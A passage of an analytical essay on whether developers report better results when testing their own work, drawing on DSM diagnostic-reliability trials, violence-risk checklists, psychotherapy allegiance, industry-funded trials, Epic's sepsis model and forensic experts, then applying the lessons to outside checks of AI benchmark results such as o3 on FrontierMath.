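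Many of the kappas for individual categories came from a handful of patients. Kirk and Kutchins found that six of the 13 Axis I kappas in the first-phase results for children were a perfect 1.0. Three of those six each depended on a single patient, one on two patients and two on four. With one patient, a kappa of 1.0 means that both clinicians gave that child the diagnosis and neither gave it to any other child. If the second clinician had disagreed about that child, kappa would have been 0.

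The DSM-5 researchers found only three categories in the 1979 paper with at least 25 cases. The kappas were 0.54 for personality disorders, 0.59 for all affective disorders (disorders of mood, such as depression) and 0.65 for the major affective disorders alone. The two affective categories belong to Axis I, and both kappas are below the overall Axis I figure of 0.66. This suggests that smaller categories, with less certain kappas, helped to raise the overall figure. The 1979 paper gave no confidence intervals, so readers could not easily tell which kappas were uncertain.

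The scoring rule was also generous, because the developers calculated agreement on broad classes of disorder instead of specific diagnoses. If one clinician diagnosed a patient with paranoid personality disorder and the other diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder, the trial counted this as agreement, because both are personality disorders. Grouping diagnoses is common and can be reasonable. Boberg and colleagues did it in their 2026 study of written cases, and acknowledged that agreement would have been lower without it. But a reader who sees a high kappa for "personality disorder" could easily assume that clinicians agreed on the specific disorder.

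These problems don't show that DSM-III was worse than DSM-II, or even that it was no better. Showing either would have required clinicians to diagnose similar patients with both manuals under the same conditions, but the field trial used only DSM-III. The developers based their claim of improvement on comparisons with older studies, which had used different patients, clinicians and methods.

*A Comparison of DSM-II and DSM-III*, by Cantwell, Mattison and colleagues, tested the two editions against each other on 24 written case histories of children and adolescents, so Kirk and Kutchins go a little too far when they write that no study ever compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition. The raters consistently found DSM-III more useful. This counts in its favour, but clinicians can prefer a manual without agreeing more often on diagnoses when they use it.

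The developers also had clinicians diagnose written case summaries. Kirk and Kutchins report that agreement was lower than in live interviews, even though everyone read the same text. This could be because clinicians reading a summary can't observe the patient's manner or ask another question. Agreement in the live interviews may also have been inflated because clinicians picked easy patients or influenced each other. The published results can't separate these explanations.

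### A more careful study by the same group

Several of the manual's developers later ran a much stricter trial of the revised edition, DSM-III-R. Kirk and Kutchins describe the study, which Janet Williams, Spitzer and others published in 1992. The team selected experienced professionals at six sites in the United States and one in Germany and trained them in several rounds. The interviewers recorded practice sessions and sent them to the project's headquarters for comment. They all used the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which the developers had designed to make clinicians ask about the same symptoms.

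The team planned to assess 500 people, including at least 20 for each specific diagnosis where possible, according to the grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding. In the end, pairs of interviewers assessed 592 people.

| Group | People | Average kappa | Range across diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | 390 | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
| People who were not psychiatric patients | 202 | 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.59 |

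Despite their training and structured interviews, the interviewers' average agreement on patients was 0.61, slightly below the 0.66 reached by the volunteers of 1979, who had followed no set interview. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the later study averaged kappas for individual diagnoses, while the earlier trial scored broad classes. Even so, the result makes it harder to believe that ordinary clinicians could routinely reach 0.66 on specific diagnoses. Kirk and Kutchins write that the findings disappointed the investigators.

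The kappa of 0.37 may be low partly because disorders are less common among people who aren't patients, and rarity alone can lower kappa. But low agreement is still a problem for researchers who want to know how many people in a country have a disorder, because they must interview this kind of group.

Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt (1994) were less pessimistic about the SCID, concluding from a review of studies that it gave highly reliable diagnoses for most disorders. A more recent meta-analysis, *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, pooled 57 studies and found only moderate agreement, with large differences between studies. It covered test-retest reliability, where people are interviewed twice, which is a harder test than having two raters judge the same interview. Some of the difference between the two reviews may also come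 from reviewers describing similar levels of agreement in different terms.

### A stricter trial of DSM-5

The American Psychiatric Association corrected many of the faults of the 1979 trial when it tested DSM-5 in 2010 and 2011. Clarke and colleagues (2013) describe the design in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*. The association's research team ran the trials centrally so that the specialist groups that drafted the diagnoses would not evaluate their own work. Staff at 11 academic centres screened patients in the order they came to the clinic, and 2,246 patients completed a first diagnostic interview. More than 86% returned for a second interview between four hours and two weeks later.

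The researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians who had never met the patient. Neither clinician knew the other's diagnosis or the category under which the patient had entered the study. Both recorded their findings directly in a central database, which made it harder for anyone to leave out an awkward case.

The trials also resembled ordinary practice more closely than the 1992 study had. The 279 clinicians received about as much training as any clinician could expect after the manual came out. They interviewed patients in their usual way, then completed a computerised checklist of symptoms. The researchers included patients with several disorders at once, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

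To get enough patients with rarer diagnoses, the team recruited extra ones and adjusted for this afterwards. Clarke and colleagues calculated that for a disorder affecting 5% of a clinic's patients, a simple random sample would need 560 people to produce a usable kappa. The adjusted design needed far fewer, but Regier and colleagues reported that it still did not produce a usable kappa for eight diagnoses.

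They obtained adequate estimates for 23 diagnoses, counting those for adults and children separately. The results for adults included the following:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% interval | The team's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
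| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (a new proposal) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

At the four adult sites that tested the diagnosis of depression, an average of about 30% of patients had it. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means that if the first clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, there was about a 50% chance that the second would too, compared with about 22% if the first did not.

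Results also varied widely between sites. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and 0.27 at the University of Texas in San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. If the association had tested these diagnoses only at the Mayo Clinic, both would have looked very reliable.

The low figure for depression can't be due to new wording, because the criteria had not changed since the fourth edition, DSM-IV. Regier and colleagues use it to gauge how much the testing method matters. In the DSM-IV trials, highly trained clinicians used structured interviews with carefully selected patients, and two clinicians often rated the same videotape. Regier and colleagues had expected lower agreement without those conditions.

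They also blame overlapping disorders. One clinician may have time to identify depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress in the same patient, while another decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms. The two would agree on post-traumatic stress and disagree on the other three. DSM-III hid some of these disagreements with rules that let a more severe diagnosis, such as schizophrenia, override a lesser one. Later editions removed many of those rules, so part of the fall in agreement since 1979 may have come from giving clinicians a harder task.

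That explanation is plausible, but the result still matters because real patients often have overlapping disorders. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, called the reliability of depression "obviously a problem", but judged the trials' results mixed overall and praised those for post-traumatic stress and borderline personality disorder.

Advocates ran these trials, as they had the DSM-III trials. The American Psychiatric Association owned the manual, and its staff designed the study, trained the clinicians and helped to write up the results. They still reported a kappa of 0.28 for one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Random assignment, blinding and central data collection had left them little room to influence the numbers, even unconsciously, but they had much more freedom in how they described the results.

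### How the labels changed

Kirk and Kutchins's central charge is that DSM-III's developers described the old manual's kappas more harshly than their own. No kappa is good or bad in itself, and Spitzer and Fleiss stated no cut-offs in 1974, so Kirk and Kutchins inferred the range of values each adjective covered from how it was used. They found that the ranges overlapped so much that a kappa of 0.60 could have fallen into any of them.

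In 1979 the developers described their results in more generous terms. Spitzer and Forman (1979), in a companion paper also titled *DSM-III field trials*, tested two more ratings in the new manual, one for the stress in a patient's life and one for how well the patient had been functioning. They called kappas of 0.58 and 0.62 "at least fair", and 0.69 and 0.80 "quite good". The DSM-5 team later published its own scale for interpreting kappa.

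| Source | How it describes kappa |
|---|---|
| Spitzer and Fleiss, on studies before DSM-III | "Satisfactory" for categories with kappas of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, "no better than fair" for 0.3 to 0.7 and "poor" for 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Spitzer and Forman, on DSM-III | "At least fair" for 0.58 and 0.62, "quite good" for 0.69 and 0.80 |
| Spitzer, Forman and Nee, on DSM-III | "Good" above 0.7 |
| A 1981 textbook by Fleiss | "Poor" below 0.4 |
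| Clarke and colleagues, on DSM-5 | "Excellent" from 0.80, "very good" from 0.60, "good" from 0.40, "questionable" from 0.20 and "unacceptable" below that |

The charge against the 1979 team is only partly convincing. Changing the label for a kappa of about 0.7 from "satisfactory" to "quite good" altered the tone more than the standard. Some of the praise was also fair. Boberg and colleagues list a kappa of 0.81 for schizophrenia in the DSM-III trials, which few people would call low. Kirk and Kutchins are more convincing when they criticise the developers for drawing such confident conclusions from uneven data. They suggest that the evidence could have supported the description "uneven, but promising".

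The change with DSM-5 is much clearer. The older studies had produced an average kappa of 0.57 for schizophrenia, which Spitzer and Fleiss described as no better than fair. In the DSM-5 trials the figure was lower, at 0.46, but the team labelled it "good". The studies differ too much to show that agreement had fallen.

Regier and colleagues concluded that most of the diagnoses they could test had good or very good reliability, with 14 of the 23 meeting that mark on their own scale. Under the textbook standard, nine of the 23 would have been rated as having poor reliability. Under the standard Spitzer's group used in 1979, only major neurocognitive disorder would have been rated good.

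In the same trials, patients and clinicians rated the severity of symptoms, and the DSM-5 team judged agreement on those ratings by a stricter scale. It used a statistic similar to kappa and called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "questionable" and anything lower "unacceptable". Clarke and colleagues explain that this scale follows the standards for psychological tests such as IQ tests. But a clinic might well use a diagnosis and a symptom score for the same decision, and it's not obvious why 0.46 should be good for one and questionable for the other.

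### The argument of 2012

In January 2012 the DSM-5 team published a commentary on how much agreement to expect. The team called a kappa above 0.8 almost miraculous, 0.6 to 0.8 a cause for celebration and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied that clinicians in ordinary practice could achieve at least 0.6, since the 1979 trial had reached 0.66 with separate interviews, and that anything lower should cause concern.

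The DSM-5 team had defended its scale by pointing out that agreement is also imperfect in other branches of medicine. Spitzer and colleagues checked the examples. In one, doctors examining children's skin infections reached kappas of 0.39 to 0.43, and the researchers who ran that study had called the result poor. The example shows that doctors in other fields also disagree, but not that their colleagues find this acceptable.

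The DSM-5 team answered with its criticisms of the 1979 trial. It also objected that an overall kappa has little meaning when agreement differs so much between diagnoses, and that Fleiss had set his standards when researchers had little experience with kappa. It said standards should reflect the agreement found for diagnoses that are useful in practice, and that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 might be tolerable for a rare disorder, where a few random errors can obscure a weak signal.

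The team had the stronger argument about the trial, because the way clinicians chose their patients in 1979 makes 0.66 weak evidence of what ordinary practice can achieve. But Spitzer's group was right to resist the labels. The point about rare disorders is sound in general, but it doesn't excuse the result for depression, which affected between 19% and 37% of patients at the adult sites that tested it. And if standards are set to match whatever agreement clinicians currently reach, they can't show that this agreement is too low.

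When the results appeared, the team had changed the label for kappas between 0.20 and 0.39 from "acceptable" to "questionable", while keeping the boundaries the same. The timing also left some doubt, because the last interviews took place on 31 October 2011, more than two months before the commentary appeared. The team presented its scale as a forecast, and the editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* refers to a statistical plan set in advance. There is therefore no reason to assume that anyone fitted the labels to the data, but publishing the scale before the first interview would have ruled it out.

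### Did DSM-III improve on its predecessor?

Surís and colleagues regard DSM-III as a major advance. It replaced untested theories about the causes of mental illness with descriptions that researchers could check, and gave clinicians a common language. They write that it so impressed the people responsible for the international classification that they brought their own criteria into line with it. These benefits don't depend on kappa reaching a particular value. Two clinicians who disagree under explicit criteria can at least work out which symptom they disagree about, which is much harder when the manual offers only a vague paragraph.

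On reliability itself, the evidence is thinner. Boberg and colleagues collected kappas from the main studies:

| Diagnosis | Studies before DSM-III | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Affective disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (depression) |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety) |

The figures in the table rise and then fall, much more likely because the middle column is too high and the methods changed afterward than because reliability really improved and then worsened. The DSM-III trials included joint interviews, which the DSM-5 trials did not, and the categories became narrower. Sources also differ on the DSM-III figures. For all affective disorders, this table gives 0.83, while the DSM-5 team quoted 0.59 from the 1979 paper, probably because the two sources drew on different phases of the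 trial or different kinds of interview.

The 1992 study is a better basis for comparison, because its authors were very careful and had good reason to hope for a high figure. Its average of 0.61 for patients is a little above the 0.52 that Spitzer and Fleiss had found for the older studies. The explicit criteria, the training and the structured interview probably all helped, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the manual. Kirk and Kutchins concluded that reliability had improved very little in three decades. The averages fit that conclusion, but it depends on comparing unlike studies, which Kirk and Kutchins criticise the developers for doing.

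In their own study of written cases, Boberg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.48. They tested the international classification, ICD-10, rather than the DSM, although both use explicit criteria. They call the result poor, but a kappa of the same size would be "good" on the DSM-5 team's scale.

Every doctor read the same text, so none of the disagreement came from asking patients different questions. The disagreement also followed a pattern. In the schizophrenia case that only 37% of doctors recognised, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors fixed on the most striking symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones that should have decided the diagnosis. This is criterion variance, the kind of disagreement that explicit criteria should reduce.

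Agreement in ordinary clinics could be higher or lower than in the study. Boberg and colleagues suggest it is probably lower still, since real patients don't present the same information to every doctor, but the DSM-III developers found less agreement on written summaries than in live interviews. The study is also a limited test of the reformers' idea, because nobody instructed the doctors to work through the criteria, and many may have diagnosed from memory or habit. Researchers could test whether the criteria themselves are at fault by giving half the doctors a checklist for each disorder and the other half only a list of the disorders' names.

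## Do people get better results when they test their own work?

Spitzer's group had a stake in DSM-III and reported high agreement for it. No disinterested team repeated the 1979 trial on similar patients, so nobody can say how much the stake affected the result. Other fields have better evidence because the same therapy, drug or test has been studied many times, both by researchers who stood to gain from a good result and by others who didn't.

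### How large is the difference?

Psychologists use standard checklists to estimate how likely an offender or psychiatric patient is to become violent. The designers of these checklists can earn money from manuals, training courses and court work, and they also publish studies of how well the checklists predict violence. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) gathered results for nine common checklists from 83 studies of 30,165 people. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a checklist flags someone who later offends divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio is 1 for a checklist that predicts no better than chance.

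The ratio was 6.22 (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26) when a study's authors included a designer of the tool, and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) when they did not. If a tool flags half of the people who never reoffend, it would flag about 86% of the people who do reoffend at a ratio of 6.22, and about 75% at a ratio of 3.08.

Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The review's regression implies that the designers' ratio was about 2.3 times the independent one, with an interval from roughly 1.1 to 4.6. Singh and colleagues first counted people at moderate risk as flagged, along with those at high risk. When they counted only those at high risk, the gap shrank and could have been due to chance.

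Psychotherapy researchers call a preference for one treatment "allegiance". Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, measured it in three ways for studies that compared treatments. Together the three measures explained 69% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.83. This probably overestimates bias, because adding measures can only raise the share of variance explained in the same data, and because researchers may prefer a treatment that works better.

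Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) report in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* that later meta-analyses gave mixed results on whether researchers get better results for the therapies they favour. When they combined the meta-analyses, they still found this allegiance effect, but a blog post, *allegiance effects* (2016), points out that reviewers who believed in the effect were more likely to find it. Violence-risk research has a similar problem. Singh and colleagues describe a review by Blair and colleagues in which three tools' scores correlated with reoffending at 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) when a tool's author took part in the study and 0.28 (0.26 to 0.31) otherwise. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped create two of the tools, re-analysed the research on those two and found similar accuracy in both groups of studies. They may have been right, since they added unpublished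 studies and removed overlapping samples, but they had a stake in the result.

The evidence on drugs and medical devices covers far more studies. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a review of 48 papers by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and less likely to find harms. A later Cochrane review, by Lundh and colleagues in 2017, drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and had much the same results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

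*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has more recent figures for 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, an odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4). Because every trial had some industry funding, the comparison can't show what fully independent researchers would have found. Doctors may also cite successful trials more often, which would raise both percentages.

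### A hospital model outside its vendor's hands

The case closest to AI testing is a computer model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, developed the model and reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

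*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (0.62 to 0.64). With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

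*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of this model and four others from the same company.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 (interval only) | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) |
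| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.80) |

Outside tests almost exactly matched Epic's figure for predicting deterioration but fell far short of its figure for sepsis. A hospital that saw only Epic's figures would have had no obvious way to tell which one to doubt.

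Outside tests don't always produce low scores. Epic later released a second version of its sepsis model that trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems, although the model still produced many false alarms.

### How results can shift without fraud

Researchers can make a product look better by comparing it with something weak. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* covers trials that compared humanistic therapy, which relies on empathy and the client's own direction, with other approaches. Many of the researchers favoured the rival approach, and many of the humanistic treatments were versions that a practitioner would not offer as serious therapy. An earlier review found that one humanistic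 therapy worked as well as other therapies for depression once the reviewers allowed for the researchers' preferences.

The choice of sample can matter as much. The sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The sample can also make an outside test understate how well a model works. Two of the three outside tests of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients and gave AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered people aged 65 or over, with or without cancer, and gave 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89. The gap between Epic's results and outside results for the sepsis model is harder to explain this way, because all 11 sites that Patel and colleagues pooled fell below the bottom of Epic's range.

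Researchers also choose how to analyse their data. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition it considered closer to what doctors mean by the word. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis. In drug trials, sponsors can emphasise "per protocol" results, which leave out patients who didn't follow the treatment plan. *Negative pressure wound therapy* lists this among the practices that critics associate with industry sponsorship, along with poor comparison treatments and restrictions on publication.

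Unpublished failures can make designers' results look better than outsiders', even if every published study is sound. Suppose designers and outsiders each run ten equally good studies, but the designers don't publish their three worst results. The designers' published average will then be higher. The evidence that this happens in violence-risk research is inconclusive. Singh and colleagues found a clear authorship effect only in journal articles, but just two of the designers' samples came from unpublished work, and the pooled ratio for those two had a wide interval (8.73, from 2.06 to 36.94).

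A tester with a stake in the result may also judge the same evidence differently than an independent one would. This is the hardest of these effects to see from outside, because a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell how another judge would have scored the same evidence.

### The experiment that assigned experts to a side

American courts often hear from psychologists hired by the prosecution or the defence, and in real cases their scores tend to favour the side that pays them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that case records can't show why, because lawyers can choose their experts. A prosecutor, for example, may hire psychologists who already give high scores.

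Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists on two tools for assessing offenders, then paid 108 of them to score case files for what appeared to be a real legal case. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence, and a lawyer spoke to each for about 15 minutes, saying he worked for that side. The experts then all scored the same offenders.

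Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both sides, a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

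Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than defence experts did on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, where a score of 30 or more is usually taken to indicate danger. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

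This experiment is the strongest evidence for biased judgement because its design rules out the other explanations. Everyone had the same files, so nobody could pick easy cases. The researchers chose the tools and collected all the scores. Random assignment made it unlikely that one side began with more skilled or more severe experts. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was a deception.

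The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Murrie acknowledged in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert was biased. The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. A stricter scoring guide may therefore reduce the bias, but it didn't eliminate it here.

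Experts can choose how to explain even a structured score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators. The comparison groups and reoffending rates they reported varied with the side that usually hired them.

The experts were poor judges of their own bias. After seeing how their scores compared, those in public jobs thought private practitioners would be vulnerable to bias, and older and younger experts suspected each other. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) reports the same pattern in surveys, where evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. A tester's sincere belief in its own fairness is therefore weak evidence that it is fair.

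Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 German psychologists and psychology students read the same summary of a child abuse case and were told at random that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants on the defence side put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those on the victim's side. A structured method for weighing rival explanations made no significant difference to either result. Many participants were students, so experienced experts might behave differently.

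### Could developers simply be better at using their own methods?

A tool's designers may train their staff more carefully and follow the manual more closely. If so, their higher accuracy is real, although ordinary users may not achieve it. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but their test was weak because studies reported training for only 36% of the samples and agreement for 54%.

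Designers may also study a tool where it works best. Nine of their 12 samples covered only violent offending, which most of the tools aim to predict, compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for type of offence, age and ethnicity, the estimated gap between designers' and independent results grew slightly but became much less certain, so chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.08). There are too few data to tell whether the choice of samples accounts for the gap.

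In psychotherapy, the link between researchers' preferences and their results could arise without bias if researchers come to favour treatments that have already proved better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues call this the true efficacy hypothesis in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, which covers 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress, provides some evidence against this hypothesis. As *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* explains, researchers' allegiance to a treatment was more closely linked to results in studies with weaker methods. If the favoured treatments were better, careful trials should show their advantage at least as clearly as careless ones.

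Different designs can separate these explanations:

| Possible explanation | A design that would test it |
|---|---|
| Developers apply the method more skilfully | Developers train outsiders, and both groups then test the same cases |
| Developers study the method where it works best | Both groups test it at each other's sites |
| Developers choose a favourable analysis | Both groups analyse the same data under a plan they fixed in advance |
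| Developers leave failures unpublished | Everyone registers studies before starting, and reviewers count the missing results |
| Developers judge the evidence generously | Researchers randomly assign judges to a side and give them identical material |

Psychotherapy researchers have tried having the same therapists deliver both treatments in a trial, so that one treatment doesn't get the better therapists. But Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2012), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, point out that therapists may prefer one of the treatments they deliver. Supporters of each treatment can instead plan and supervise their own side of the trial. That gives both treatments a fair chance, but it doesn't show how well either works when the therapist has no strong preference.

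### What carries over to AI testing

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI evaluations, so nobody can use an odds ratio from violence checklists to work out how far to adjust a developer's score on a biology test. But AI developers make the same kinds of choices, including which older model to compare with, which tasks to include and which runs to report. Automatic scoring removes some human judgement but leaves these choices in place. A computer calculated every score in the sepsis studies, and the Michigan result was still at least 0.13 below Epic's range.

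The designer of a violence checklist wants a high score and may be unusually good at getting one, so it is hard to tell whether self-interest or skill explains a high score. The same is true when an AI company tests its model's programming. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, skill at drawing out what the model can do should raise a score that the company would rather keep low. If outsiders with less access and less practice find more dangerous ability than the developer did, the developer's greater skill can't explain the difference, though task difficulty or a different version of the model might.

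Developers could cheaply adapt the forensic experiment by giving human graders identical transcripts and telling each grader at random that the model came from their own company or from a rival. AI graders would allow an even closer comparison, because the same one could grade a transcript under both labels in separate sessions, whereas a person would remember the first reading.

Time is a more serious obstacle. Singh and colleagues searched 45 years of research and found only 12 samples from the designers of nine tools. AI companies replace their models within months, so outsiders will rarely test a single model often enough to measure the gap precisely. They could pool results across many models, as Patel and colleagues did for Epic's models. But one average could hide differences as large as those between the sepsis and deterioration models.

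## What happens when outsiders repeat a developer's test?

Outsiders rarely test one AI model often enough to measure developers' bias statistically, but they have repeated or reviewed some individual results. How much each check reveals depends on what the outsider kept the same. If an outsider changes the model version, the tasks and the harness together and gets a lower score, it is hard to tell which change caused it.

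### Confirming a result or testing the claim

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, divides outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its test and whether the evidence supports its conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they test the same claim with their own methods. Developers also hire outsiders to supply expertise they lack, which the Forum calls supplementation, but this is mainly a way to improve the developer's own testing, not to check it.

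| Type of check | What outsiders do | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing (confirmation) | Run the developer's test again with the same prompts and scoring | Faults in the tasks themselves |
| Methodology review (confirmation) | Judge whether the test measures what the developer claims | Errors that appear only when someone runs the test |
| Holistic review (confirmation) | Follow the argument from the results to the release decision | Differences between the safeguards on paper and those in use |
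| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Test the claim with their own tasks and methods | Abilities that their methods fail to draw out |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would | Attacks they don't think of |

The Forum uses "replication testing" to mean re-running the developer's test; open-ended assessment is closer to independent replication. The Forum writes that assessors usually re-run only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A re-run can expose mistakes in the original set-up, or a score that depends heavily on small changes to the prompt. But if the tasks are bad, a perfect re-run will produce the same misleading score.

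### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its unreleased model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, published its own result for o3 the following April. The score was about 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*.

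| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Version released to the public |
| Problems | Probably an earlier set of 180 | 290 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Computing power per problem | "Aggressive" settings, in OpenAI's words | Settings open to ordinary users |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

OpenAI and Epoch AI got different results when they ran the same benchmark on a model with the same name. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch says that it had no part in OpenAI's runs and that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

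Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. The different set of problems probably doesn't explain all of it either. Even if Epoch's 290 problems included all 180 of the earlier ones, and o3 solved a quarter of those and none of the others, it would still have scored about 15.5%.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a different set of reasoning puzzles, has better evidence about the model itself because it tested both versions of o3. In December 2024, the preview scored 76% on the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 test with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* gives scores of 41% and 53% for the released model at two settings. The tester and the test were the same, so most of the drop must have come from the model and the computing power it used. OpenAI confirmed that the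 released o3 was a different model from the preview.

OpenAI's figure may therefore have been accurate for the system it tested. Its announcement also included a second score of 10% or less, close to Epoch's later result. But the headline figure was a poor guide to how well the system customers could use four months later performed.

An outsider's lower score can be less accurate than the developer's if the outsider's set-up holds models back, as Epoch's may have done. Epoch limits how much text a model can read and write while working on a problem. It raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it.

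According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI also commissioned and owned 300 problems for the test and could see them and their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. OpenAI's funding became public on the day it announced the o3 result.

A developer with the answers could train its model on them. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that ruled this out, and there is no evidence that OpenAI broke it. Running the same problems again couldn't show whether it had, because a model that had memorised the answers would do well both times. Epoch therefore planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This is a sensible safeguard, but the set is small. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems could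 score from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance, so only a large difference between the two sets would be convincing evidence of memorisation.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

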